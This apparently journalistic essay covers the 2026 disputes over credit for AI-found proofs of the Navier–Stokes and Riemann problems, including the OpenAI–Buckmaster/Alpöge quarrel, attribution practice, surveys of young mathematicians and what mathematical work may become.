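Mathematicians now usually establish priority by posting a preprint, a paper put online before any referee has read it. Most pure mathematicians list authors alphabetically, so the order does not show how much each one contributed. All of the authors are responsible for the paper and have to correct or withdraw it if it is wrong.

A paper cites the people whose ideas it uses. A citation is a smaller reward than authorship, but it lets readers trace an idea to its source, and it is often all that someone gets for starting an approach that others finish. Prizes go to very few people, and prize committees rely on the same record of papers and citations.

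Mathematicians also rely on each other's restraint. Someone who hears that a colleague is close to a result may give them time to finish, or offer to publish at the same time. Restraint carries little risk when nobody else could finish within months.

### A year of work on fluids

The Navier–Stokes dispute of September 2026 strained all of these customs. The equations contain a term for an outside force, such as somebody stirring the fluid. Most experts leave the term out, according to Scientific American, because they assume it makes no difference to whether a flow can break down. But the official prize problem can be settled by proving any one of four statements, labelled A to D. A and B are the claims that flows without an outside force always stay smooth. C and D are the claims that some flow breaks down, and they permit a smooth outside force.

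Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa saw that this neglected term might help them approach the problem. Their method adds ripples to a fluid in layers, each much finer than the last. Alpöge and Buckmaster, in *Blowup for the Boussinesq Equations with Smooth Forcing*, describe how this works for a fluid of uneven density. Cold, heavy fluid above warm, light fluid is unstable, so a small ripple grows. The ripple steepens the change in temperature, which makes the next, finer ripple grow. The stages get shorter, so infinitely many fit into a finite time, and the steepness increases without limit. The difficulty is keeping the outside force smooth until the very end. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had made the method work only with rougher forces.

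Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge took up this approach about a year before the dispute. According to *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), eChai Ventures' compilation of posts and statements, they worked privately, with no formal backing from either employer, and Buckmaster paid for the AI tools out of his research funds. Progress was slow until 15 August, when they found a proof with smooth forces for the Boussinesq equations, which describe a fluid of uneven density, and for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

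In the "AI statement" section of their Boussinesq paper, they say that they used both Claude and OpenAI's programming agent Codex, and that they generally put all of their drafts into Codex. They call the first write-up they produced with Claude "the worst writeup we had ever seen in the history of mathematics". They give "the primary intellectual credit" for the strategy to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. In a separate statement, Buckmaster wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal.

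### The 88-hour run

The two sides disagree about what they said to each other, but the dates they give are consistent. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) and from Buckmaster's statement, which The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) summarizes.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
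| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain their main results |
| 22 August | They verify a first proof in Lean |
| 28 August | OpenAI begins training a new internal model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears a rumour that somebody has solved two Millennium problems, and sets its model to work on all the open ones |
| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI, who asks for details and offers computing power |
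| 5 September | OpenAI's agents find a Navier–Stokes proof |
| 6 September | OpenAI finishes checking the proof in Lean, and its researchers speak to Buckmaster |
| 7 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish their results, and Buckmaster publishes his statement |
| 8 September | OpenAI announces and publishes its proof |

OpenAI divided its AI agents into groups and gave them different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups worked on versions A and B and others on C and D. The company also set easier problems, such as whether the Euler equations can break down without any outside force. Nearly 100 agents proved in about 50 hours that the equations can break down this way.

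OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. Its staff used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others, and switched to a further-trained version of the model during the run. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Translating it into Lean took another 17 hours. OpenAI told reporters that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career*.

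The proof establishes C and D, so it solves the problem as officially stated. It does not settle the version without an outside force, which *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes as more interesting and probably much harder. The stronger result that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced on 20 November needs no outside force.

### What happened on the calls

OpenAI says the rumour led it to believe that the pair had solved Navier–Stokes too, and that it contacted them because it wanted to publish at the same time and recognize their priority. This is consistent with Sébastien Bubeck's first text to Alpöge, in which he wrote, "All the academic accolades for this historic result goes to you and Tristan", as quoted in TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. Bubeck says he was surprised to learn from Buckmaster that the pair had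 solved the Euler problem instead.

Buckmaster says he turned down two offers. Under one, the pair would publish their Euler result and OpenAI would publish its Navier–Stokes result the next day. Under the other, he alone would write a paper presenting the Navier–Stokes result and acknowledging that OpenAI's model had found it. He also says that Bubeck "twice asserted that he wanted Levent removed from authorship". Bubeck replies that he "never ever" asked for Alpöge to be removed from his own work. Bubeck says they were discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's proof with Buckmaster as lead author, and that he thought it would be inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work.

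These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Bubeck's denial is about the pair's own papers, while Buckmaster's complaint, at least as The Pioneer reports it, is about a possible new one. The accounts still differ over the prize. Alpöge was on neither call, but he wrote that he had heard about an offer of a Millennium Prize if he came off the paper. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says the company offered to suggest that the pair receive the prize, and he doesn't mention any such condition.

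Both sides agree that Bubeck made a remark about Buckmaster ruining or risking his career by going public. Buckmaster took it as a threat. Bubeck says he was responding to a threat to take unfounded accusations to the press, and that he withdrew the remark at once and apologized for an "extremely poor choice of words".

They also disagree about how much people helped the model. Bubeck's text to Alpöge said "very little human input", but Buckmaster says he learned during the call that a whole team had been working on the problem. OpenAI's published account, in which staff redirected agents and passed ideas between groups, is closer to Buckmaster's version. Bubeck adds that nobody on the team knew enough about fluids to contribute to the mathematics. That could also be true, since the staff could have managed the search without supplying its ideas.

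### Did the pair's work reach the model?

OpenAI could have benefited from the pair's work in two ways: by hearing about their method, or by training its model on their drafts.

Altman confirms that rumours prompted the effort. Buckmaster was suspicious because OpenAI's proof used an outside force, and he knew of almost nobody else trying that route. However, two of the four official statements permit a force, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they may have found Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach independently. Elliot Glazer of the research group Epoch AI tried to trace the rumour. He heard that it originally claimed Claude had proved Navier–Stokes "true", meaning that flows always stay smooth, which would have pointed OpenAI in the wrong direction. But Buckmaster says that Alpöge had received tips that OpenAI knew about their progress, and it is unclear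 what those tips referred to.

Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof uses a similar method to the pair's, while its Euler proof is completely different. After a first look, Alpöge thought the Navier–Stokes proof was closer to another Euler proof that he and Buckmaster had found but not published. The similarity could mean that the model had learned from their drafts, or that two groups building on the same earlier papers had similar ideas.

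OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that nobody accessed "specific user data" to solve the problem. But it wrote that it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models, though it considered this unlikely. De-identified data is text with names and account details removed, but any mathematics in it remains.

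A day later the company told the New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system, even through training. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes this stronger denial. Two months is long enough to include the August breakthrough but not the whole year of work.

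Buckmaster pointed out that OpenAI had begun training its model after he and Alpöge found their result, and asked whether it was ethical to use customers' data to "scoop" them. But knowing when training started does not show what data OpenAI used. To find out, outsiders would need to know which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI was allowed to train on that data, and what the agents' logs contain. As of 12 September, OpenAI had not released the logs or the evidence behind its denial, and neither side had cited an independent inquiry.

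The pair were first with forced Euler, as OpenAI acknowledges, and OpenAI was first to publish a proof of C and D. OpenAI began its work after hearing a rumour that it later connected to the pair. Nobody has shown that the pair's method or drafts reached the model, and Buckmaster wrote, "I am not accusing anyone of anything." But OpenAI has not published enough for others to rule this out.

Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa received little attention in the quarrel, although both sides' Navier–Stokes work follows an approach they pioneered. According to eChai Ventures, OpenAI's post announcing the proof mentioned neither of them. Córdoba told Howlett that he and Martínez-Zoroa were "a little bit in shock".

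### A human proof released too early

Alpöge's announcement in November put Alessandro Masullo of Stanford University, who wrote the 940-page human proof, in a difficult position. The number theorist Brian Conrad had been reviewing the manuscript, *The Music of the Primes*, for months. The plan was to spend another year improving it and consulting experts, according to APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026).

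Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted Masullo's manuscript with a notice that he described as hurried. Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a blog post relaying Scientific American's coverage, reports Conrad's view that Vakil and Masullo faced "two unpalatable options": release an unfinished paper or watch an AI company take the credit first.

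Masullo started from André Weil's formula, which relates a sum over the primes to a sum over the zeros of the zeta function. Alain Connes had reworked it to cover only finitely many primes, and Masullo tried to include them all. He then measured functions so coarsely that any zero outside a narrow band around the middle line should drop out of the formula. Making the band ever narrower would leave only zeros on the line.

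People using AI found errors within eight hours, according to 大皖新闻's *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026), although Masullo and Conrad already knew of some gaps. The volunteers who formalized the argument then found the step that assumes the Riemann hypothesis. The manuscript is therefore not a proof as it stands. Conrad said it was "undergoing major revision", and Vakil told readers that Masullo would have to resolve the problems before anyone could accept it, as IANS (2026) reported.

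If Masullo can repair the argument, his would still be the second proof, though it could be valuable because people can read it and it aims to cover a wider family of functions than Alpöge's. But the early release took away a year of private correction, in which he might have found the worst mistakes before strangers did, as most authors do.

### Alpöge's share and Claude's

In his note, Alpöge gives Claude a large share of the credit for the Riemann proof. He says he combined two ideas in a simple case and steered Claude towards the setting where he expected them to work for the real problem. Claude then far outpaced him, he writes, for example by suggesting the long chain of theta lifts. Claude also compiled the timeline in the note. Alpöge praises OpenAI's mathematicians too, and says he recognized one of their published arguments as a simpler form of Stepanov's method.

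Outsiders cannot check this division of labour without records of Alpöge's sessions with Claude. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and benefits when people believe that its model did the hardest part. But he had wanted to solve this problem since he was a student and had personal reasons to claim more of the work for himself.

Others have labelled the proof in different ways. Landymore quotes the Lean and Mathlib communities, who wrote of "Alpöge's proof" and congratulated him on it. Rubinstein (2026) puts both names in the title, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, and credits the shortened version to Luke Sernau, "with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude". OpenAI's 722 October manuscripts carry only the company's name.

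### Tool, contributor or no author

Mathematicians who treat AI as a tool list only people as authors and describe how they used it, as Appel and Haken did with their computer in 1976. This practice makes somebody responsible for the paper, and readers can learn from a good description, like Alpöge and Buckmaster's AI statement, which systems the authors used and for what. But when the tool supplied the main idea, readers who look only at the names will wrongly credit the people listed.

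Naming the AI system as a contributor describes such a paper more accurately. The practice has a precedent in the mathematician Doron Zeilberger, who has for decades listed his computer as a co-author under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad. But journals generally reject AI systems as authors, because a model cannot answer for an error or agree to a correction. Readers also learn less from a model's name than they might expect. Alpöge, for example, used an internal version of Claude that nobody outside Anthropic can query. Putting "Claude" in the title of a famous theorem also gives Anthropic free advertising.

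OpenAI's approach in October avoids crediting people with work they did not do. Mathematicians have used collective names before. An open online collaboration on the gaps between primes published as D. H. J. Polymath, but its discussions were public, so anyone could look up who had suggested what. Readers of OpenAI's manuscripts cannot do that. The company has taken some responsibility for the proofs by withdrawing and repairing some of them, but readers still don't know whom to ask about a particular argument or who decided that it was new.

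A statement of contributions seems more useful than any of these labels. It could record who chose the problem, who supplied the strategy, who or what found the proof, and who checked and explained it. It would also credit people whom author lists leave out. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) counts the people who wrote the formal statement for Mathlib years earlier among the referees of the Riemann proof. They did nothing on 20 November, but the quick verification depended on their work. The Leiden Declaration, a statement of principles from June, also asks for disclosure and human responsibility.

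### Who could win the million dollars?

The Clay Mathematics Institute has to decide who gets credit for a solution because it awards prize money. Under its rules, which predate all of these proofs, a solution must first appear in a refereed publication of worldwide repute, or in another form that the institute's advisers accept. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept the result. The institute may also recognize earlier work on which the solution depends.

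OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the Navier–Stokes prize. Buckmaster and Alpöge have the stronger result, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa have a good case for being recognized as the source of the method. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge has released Lean code and a short note, but neither is a refereed paper, so the two-year waiting period may not have started. Awarding a prize for either problem before late 2028 would require changing the rules.

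The institute has awarded one of the seven prizes so far, to Grigori Perelman in 2010 for the Poincaré conjecture. He had posted his proof online without submitting it to a journal, so an unusual form of publication doesn't necessarily rule out an award. He refused the money, partly because he thought Richard Hamilton, who had devised the method Perelman completed, deserved as much credit.

### Why honest attribution is difficult

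Authors who say that AI found their main idea may lose credit for the whole paper. If two mathematicians write equally good papers with equal help from AI and only one mentions it, a reader who discounts AI-assisted work will rank the honest author lower. Nobody can reliably detect undisclosed AI use, so staying silent carries little risk. If many authors reason this way, disclosure will become rare, and readers will no longer be able to assume that people did the work in a paper that doesn't mention AI.

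Disclosure counted against Alpöge in the September dispute. Bubeck says the pair had told OpenAI that they used internal Anthropic models on their Euler proof, and gives this as his reason for not treating Alpöge as an independent academic. That dispute was between rival companies, and there is little evidence yet of how large the penalty is in ordinary academic life, where much will depend on how committees weigh AI-assisted papers. Requiring a statement in every paper, even if it only says "no AI", would help somewhat, because an author who wanted to hide the help would have to lie rather than just omit it.

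Even honest authors may fail to cite the right people, because a language model does not keep a record of where its ideas came from. During training, each piece of text slightly adjusts a huge collection of numbers, without any record of which text caused which change. When the model later uses an idea, it may be unable to identify whether the idea came from one paper, from fifty, or from combining them. It can search for references afterwards, but it will find papers that resemble its argument, which are not always the ones it learned from. Training a model to find correct proofs also does not teach it to cite, because a proof can be correct without citations.

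This helps to explain the many citation faults that First Proof's referees found. In August, Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that one of OpenAI's ten Astra results, on packing spheres, relied on his 2016 paper. He complained that the company was "running roughshod over the work of others who came before them". OpenAI said it would make updates "consistent with standard academic practice". People forget sources too, but colleagues can ask them where an idea came from.

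### Will people still share half-finished ideas?

Sharing a partial idea used to be fairly safe, because even a strong competitor would need months to complete it. OpenAI took about four days to get from a rumour to a proof. Mathematicians most need to discuss promising ideas that they haven't yet proved, and those are now the easiest to lose credit for.

Terence Tao gave the example of gaps between primes in posts collected by eChai Ventures. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. Other mathematicians, many of them working together openly online, lowered that number to 246 within about a year. On 31 August 2026 the mathematician Stadlmann released a preprint that lowered it to 240. By Tao's timeline, AI companies were racing to announce their own improvements three days later. Tao also imagined what might have happened if today's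 AI companies had existed in 2013. In his version, Zhang remains an adjunct lecturer, and James Maynard, who actually went on to win a Fields Medal, leaves the field.

The tools themselves are another reason for caution. In *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, Mills (2026) asks whether researchers can safely use an AI company's products for unpublished work when the company might compete with them. OpenAI says it does not train on enterprise customers' data by default and that people with personal accounts can opt out. Researchers could also avoid sharing their work by running an open-weight model on their own machines, but the only open-weight system in First Proof's October round solved none of the ten problems.

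Buckmaster and Alpöge kept their work secret, but a garbled rumour started a race, and they published sooner than they wanted. Buckmaster had hoped to spend weeks making the papers readable, and he apologized for the Euler write-up, which he called "AI slop".

Mathematicians could protect their priority by publishing an encrypted proof and revealing the key later, as the First Proof team did with its answers and much as Newton did with his anagram. This would show who had an idea first, but nobody else could build on it until its owner released the key.

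## Why do mathematics if machines can prove the theorems?

Mathematicians want credit for their theorems partly because their jobs depend on it. But many also enjoy solving hard problems, and no rule about credit can restore that enjoyment if machines solve the problems first. After OpenAI's October release, people across the profession publicly asked what would be left for them to do.

### The first days after the release

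Two days after the release, the communal blog Proofs and Prompts began gathering short responses in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Its hosts wanted a snapshot of the community's "gut feeling", and the collection records what people felt before they had time to work out a position. The contributors chose to write in, so the collection can't show how common any view is. The hosts also left out affiliations and career stages, so a reader often can't tell a professor from a student.

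Tim Santens had thought of the partial version of the Riemann hypothesis as "complete science fiction". Xiaolei Wu, a group theorist, woke up to many messages containing the same PDF, which included almost all the major open problems in the field. Wu had tried one of them on ChatGPT many times and had expected this to happen about a year later. Some people online were still claiming that the solved problems in their own fields had not been so important, but Wu had "already passed that stage".

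Roman Sauer found his own work in the release. A favourite trick of his is to replace a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave in the long run. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, which Hannah Alpert later extended in another paper. OpenAI's model had drawn on the trick and both papers to solve two problems that seemed to him unrelated. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and wrote that he was stunned.

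Other contributors wrote about loss. Nicholas Williams pointed out that mathematicians work out what the good conjectures are as well as solving open problems. Still, he felt that the era in which solving problems set mathematicians apart had ended, and that this "feels sad for those of us who like to solve problems". Henry Bradford worried most that bright young people would no longer have a reason to put in the years of effort needed before they can contribute anything to mathematics.

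Henry Wilton was angry. He counted more than a dozen problems on the list that he cares about a lot. He argued that open problems are a resource mathematicians built up over decades or centuries, and that they give a field long-term goals and a way to measure progress. He thought someone trying to destroy the mathematical community could hardly do better than to publish so many solutions at once.

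The release added answers that all mathematicians can use, but it also took away the chance to solve those problems first, along with goals that many people shared. Mathematicians can pose new problems, but they need time to agree on which ones deserve years of work, and a model can attempt thousands at once.

The Association for Human Mathematics made a similar complaint more bluntly: "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) replied by imagining that when the self-taught Ramanujan sent G. H. Hardy pages of strange new identities, Hardy asked who had asked him to prove them. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks people should prove theorems only when mathematicians ask for them. It doesn't answer Wilton, because Ramanujan's work gave other mathematicians more to do.

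### What surveys have found

No survey seems to have used a random sample of mathematicians. In the largest, *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026), three MIT graduate students published answers from 268 people at nearly 60 institutions. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdocs. The online form was open from 17 September to 8 October, so nearly everyone answered before they knew about the October release.

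The students published most of their results as charts. The figures below, apart from the 70%, are Romero's readings of those charts in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026).

| Question, in paraphrase | Answers |
|---|---|
| Have recent months made you more or less likely to stay in academic mathematics? | 70% less, 9% more |
| Has AI raised or lowered your motivation to do research? | 77% lowered, 10% raised |
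| If you use AI for your research, do you enjoy doing so? | 55% no, 31% yes |
| Will AI make it harder or easier for you to get a tenure-track job? | 76% harder, 7% easier |
| How would you feel about AI solving a problem you've worked on? | 86 people very unhappy, 6 very happy (of 264) |

Brandenberger and her co-authors warn that this was not a rigorous study. They circulated the form through colleagues, departmental mailing lists and group chats, and upset people may have been more likely to fill it in. The first question also measures only the direction of a change. Someone whose chance of staying fell from 95% to 90% counts the same as someone who has decided to leave, so the result does not mean that 70% of young mathematicians are leaving. But a moderate bias in who answered would not reverse a result of 77% against 10%.

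Other studies are smaller and asked different questions. For *The Social Proof*, dsleo (2025) interviewed 30 mathematicians and found that they mostly gave AI tedious jobs such as searching the literature. *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026) covers 31 people interested in formalization, who generally wanted to keep high-level control of their projects. For *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, a reporter for Understanding AI spoke to more than 20 mathematicians at the Philadelphia congress in July and was surprised that many felt optimistic about their own work, at least in the near term. The groups differed too much for these results to show that mathematicians' mood has shifted from calm to gloom. Established professors were well represented in Philadelphia, but the MIT survey deliberately excluded them.

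Job security probably explains part of the gap. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, says he would be thrilled by AI if he could freeze the present moment, because it helps him understand ideas that interest him. He also thinks students and untenured researchers are understandably "freaking out".

### Were theorems ever the point?

Most answers from mathematicians start from Thurston's claim that the goal of mathematics is human understanding. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, turned this claim into an argument about economics shortly before the October release. He writes that the product of mathematical work is understanding, which each person has to rebuild for themselves, and that theorems, proofs and counterexamples are only the residue of that work. For example, anyone can look up that the first n odd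 numbers add up to n², but a student who has seen why can go on to ask about cubes.

Universities and funders use grants and publication counts to reward theorems, which are a by-product of mathematics, but they don't directly reward its real product, understanding. Collas therefore thinks AI has exposed an old mistake rather than made a new one. Machines are reducing the effort of proving theorems towards zero, while understanding is scarce and nobody has worked out how to fund it.

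In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis, who left academic mathematics to found a machine-learning company, criticizes the unwritten "honor code" that mathematicians live by. He says that under this code, definitions earn no credit, explaining other people's work counts against you, and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems. Bessis is best known for proving a classical conjecture about a family of symmetry groups, but he thinks his real achievement was a pair of definitions in an earlier paper that he never submitted to a journal. He calls the David who proved the conjecture a "social parasite" of the David who wrote the definitions.

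The code was still useful. Good concepts are hard to judge, but anyone can tell whether a famous conjecture has been solved. When people could prove hard theorems only by inventing concepts, a solved conjecture was good evidence that its solver had invented some. It no longer is, because AI can prove theorems in another way. Bessis expects the literature to contain an enormous "Overhang" of results that follow from facts nobody has connected. A mathematician reads a few hundred papers in a career, whereas a model can train on nearly the whole literature. The appearance of Sauer's trick in two distant problems is the kind of connection Bessis had in mind.

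Bessis acknowledges that this argument can sound like "an all-too-convenient excuse" now that machines prove theorems, but he points out that Thurston was making it long before AI could do so. This shows that Bessis didn't invent the argument in response to AI, but not that the profession believed it. Departments and prize committees went on rewarding theorems for decades after Thurston's essay. This emphasis on theorems isn't universal, though. A mathematics professor who commented on the essay said that colleagues outside the elite departments care more about what a person brings to the community.

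### Will questions and theories stay with people?

If people no longer prove the theorems, they might still choose the questions and build the theories. Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal in July, told reporters that mathematicians would supply new ideas and frameworks while AI filled in technical details. As AI improved, he said, "we'll redefine what are technical details". He expected the joy of the subject to survive. Shing-Tung Yau, an older medallist, calls the Riemann proof a good omen, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). He expects machines to give answers first and people to then work out the reasons. He thinks taste, the sense of which problems deserve study, will be the hardest human ability to replace.

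Jordan Ellenberg wrote in 2014 that people stop calling something mathematics once a laptop can do it. He compared mathematicians to action heroes outrunning a fireball. Jacob Tsimerman doubts that they can stay ahead of the machines. He told Understanding AI that people had said AI would never do mathematics, and then that it would do contests but never research. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI thinks the evidence is consistent both with a limit on how original AI can be and with AI steadily becoming more original.

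Collas and Bessis do not claim that theory-building is safe either. Collas says that no system yet chooses which definitions are worth making, but he knows of nothing that rules it out. He argues that somebody would still have to recognize a good choice. A model might learn to do that too, though he suspects it would only imitate past taste. Bessis expects machines to surpass people eventually in every kind of mathematical creativity. Both men therefore base their case for doing mathematics on people wanting to understand things, whatever machines can do.

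Leaving theories to people and proofs to machines creates a second difficulty. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist whom Bessis quotes, cares most about definitions but says that nobody can find the right ones "by pure thought". Mathematicians find them by working on a problem they can't solve without the right concept. If a machine solves the problem first, people lose that reason to look for the concept. One respondent to the MIT survey already found it harder to justify building up mathematical machinery in small steps "when the test problem at the end is bashed out". People could therefore develop less theory even if machines never learn to develop it.

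Sauer opposes retreating to whatever still seems uniquely human. He expects a profession that does so to have a smaller role each year, and thinks mathematicians should instead "radically expand" their idea of what they are and do. He doesn't say how, but Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) suggest in *Mathematics of the Future* that mathematicians could explore the much larger range of mathematics that AI opens up, interpret and connect what it finds, and repair errors in the existing literature. There is plenty of real work of each kind, but AI can also help with all of it, so expanding the role doesn't make it any more secure.

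### Is mathematics like chess?

People use the comparison with chess both to alarm mathematicians and to comfort them. In the alarming version, mathematics is a closed system with fixed rules, so machines will master it as they mastered chess and Go. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made roughly this argument in a speech that prompted Bessis's essay. The German Mathematical Society rejected the argument in a statement on 13 November.

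*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, by Shurui Liu of Stanford University, distinguishes research from contests such as the Olympiad, where the syllabus is fixed, every problem has a solution and thousands of old problems are available for practice. A research problem may be unsolvable with existing methods, and it is hard to tell whether a partial step is progress. These differences are real, but they protected research from AI less than many people expected, since AI has now solved hundreds of research problems.

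Bessis has a better objection, which is that a proof, unlike a win at chess, doesn't defeat anybody. He feared that the public would still see a famous machine proof as a human defeat, and that mathematicians who objected would look like sore losers. Writing between the first two rounds of First Proof, he imagined an AI company producing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a year, though he did not expect exactly that. The real one came well within the year and was more than eight times as long.

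People still love chess, although computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s. This suggests that people will go on doing mathematics for pleasure, but it gives little reason to think that anyone will pay them to do it. Spectators and sponsors support top chess players because they want to watch people play, and few would pay to watch someone prove a lemma. Mathematicians live mostly on university salaries and public grants, and a funder that believes it is buying theorems can now get them more cheaply from machines. One respondent to the MIT survey imagined an administrator choosing between $2,000 of AI use for a professor and a postdoc at $40,000 a year, and had "no faith in admin to make the right decision".

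There are some signs of this pressure. Understanding AI mentions a White House report that argued for moving money away from "legacy" research institutions and used AI in mathematics as a case study. Boston Review reports that cuts to graduate programmes eliminated 200 mathematics PhD places in the United States in one year, although it does not attribute the cuts to AI. Departments have some protection because universities still need people to teach.

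Bessis suggests a way to divide funding. He would spend ten billion dollars on computing for the equations of hot plasma if it would speed up fusion power, even if nobody understood the answer for a century, but he wouldn't say the same of the Riemann hypothesis. This distinction gives funders a reason to pay people to do pure mathematics, provided that the public wants somebody to understand it, though nobody has really asked the public whether it does.

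### After the heroic age

Tao thinks the scale of the work will change. In an October interview that McBurnett quotes, he said that mathematics is moving into an "industrial era". He saw something romantic in the older way of working, as when Andrew Wiles spent seven years alone in an attic on Fermat's Last Theorem, and he admitted that "some things are being lost". McBurnett compares the change to those in physics and biology, where thousands of people now work on a single particle detector and large teams mapped the human genome.

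The comparison is encouraging because those sciences still employ many people who find their work meaningful. But a particle detector needs thousands of people to build and run it, while OpenAI's search for a Navier–Stokes proof used about 10,000 agents and a small staff. Most of the company's October results took one agent and one prompt. Industrial mathematics could end up with many machines and few workers. The work that has drawn large groups of people is checking and explaining, as when about ninety volunteers formalized Masullo's manuscript.

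Tao wants the profession to put less weight on being first and more on this kind of work. In his July lecture, he said mathematicians used to have several goals and could leave them vague because work toward one also served the others. Solving a hard problem also taught people something and gave them colleagues to talk to, but a machine can now solve the problem without providing either benefit.

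### Understanding without the race

Too few people may want the job Tao describes. Brandenberger and her co-authors asked whether respondents would still want a career in mathematics if "proof digestion" became the main creative task. DeepTech reports that more than half said no. Yet the same respondents chose deep understanding and beauty as their favourite parts of mathematics more often than solving problems.

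In the written answers, one respondent doubted that anyone would pay for proofs to be digested on a large scale, and suspected that most people promoting the idea already have tenure. Others believe that they understand a proof properly only after struggling with the problem themselves. One compared a finished AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks: every plank is sound, but someone who has never climbed through the valley doesn't know why the bridge has to be there. Another felt demoted "from collaborator to machine checker" after several professors sent them AI-generated proofs to check.

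Some mathematicians may want understanding very much and still not want to spend their careers tidying up a machine's work. They seem to value understanding that they reach through their own questions. Some get this with AI's help. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, told Understanding AI that he is now more motivated to read difficult textbooks because AI has already shown him which results he needs. But one survey respondent said, "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine."

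A thought experiment by Daniel Litt supports the relaxed view. He imagines a library that contains a proof of every theorem, with guides who can find and explain any of them. He thinks a mathematician who walked in would be overjoyed and would start asking questions at once. That seems right for someone like Litt, who already has questions he badly wants answered, but students usually acquire such questions by working on problems that nobody can answer for them. Etingof and Gerovitch cite Jean-Pierre Serre, who spoke on his hundredth birthday in September of the pleasure of watching mathematics move forward, though Serre had a lifetime of discoveries behind him.

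An AI company can win the race to a proof before the work of understanding it is complete, as happened in early 2026. Volunteers around Mathlib had been working for years on a formal proof of Maryna Viazovska's theorems about packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. The start-up Math Inc built on their work and finished first, with 200,000 lines of code that nobody could easily reuse. Somebody still had to turn the code into a proper part of the library, but Bessis notes that whoever did so would get no reward, because Math Inc had already taken the prize for being first. Patrick Massot, an expert in formalization, predicted that AI companies would turn the area into "a giant radioactive wasteland", and advised young people to choose projects less likely to attract them.

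Massot was making a forecast, and the later rush to explain the Riemann proof suggests he was wrong. People from several universities started within days, without waiting for the rules on credit to change. However, the theorem is the most famous in mathematics, and explaining its proof brings some fame too. Most of the 372 problems in the October release have no such audience. The desire to understand seems enough to get the best-known results explained, but somebody will probably have to pay for or otherwise reward explanations of the rest.

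Etingof and Gerovitch expect rewards to shift without much of a fight. They compare mathematicians to the citizens of a town that uses gold as money, just after visitors arrive who can turn anything into gold. There is little point in fighting over gold after that, and people will need another currency. This may well be how it ends, but the change could be hard on those who have spent ten years saving up gold. (Etingof has consulted part-time for Anthropic since July, though he says his views are older than that.)

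### Mathematics with fewer mathematicians

In his *Notes*, Liu writes that the progress of mathematics and the survival of mathematicians "may diverge", meaning that the subject could do very well while the profession shrinks. He thinks people should aim for the progress of mathematics.

Whether that is possible depends on what counts as mathematics. If mathematics is a stock of theorems, it can grow with hardly any people involved. If Collas is right that the product is human understanding, fewer mathematicians would normally mean less mathematics, however many proofs the machines wrote. Timothy Gowers has described how the literature might become vastly larger but have no community of experts who share an understanding of any part of it, like old papers on forgotten subjects that nobody reads. A survey respondent expected AI to reduce collective understanding even if it could answer every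 question, because fewer people would get the chance to study.

Amateurs could make up some of the difference. Liu describes a group of colleagues he calls "Wanderers", who simply enjoy understanding mathematics and take literature as their model because it has both professionals and amateurs. AI tutors would make it easier to pursue mathematics as an amateur. But people may not be able to learn the hardest parts of the subject in their spare time, since professionals need years of full-time study to learn them.

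Liu would protect mathematicians who prefer to work without AI, because no one can be sure they won't be needed in the long run. Protecting them would be a form of insurance, and the case for it holds even if one expects machines to do everything better. Experts take many years to train and mostly learn from other experts, so a society that lost them could not quickly replace them.

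## How should students of mathematics be trained now?

Becoming a research mathematician takes about ten years of study, first for an undergraduate degree and then for a doctorate. Students start with problems that their teachers can already solve, then take exams, work on a small research problem and write a thesis. AI can now do much of this work for them, often better than they could. But universities set the work because students learn from doing it, not because anyone needs another proof of a standard theorem.

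### What each stage teaches

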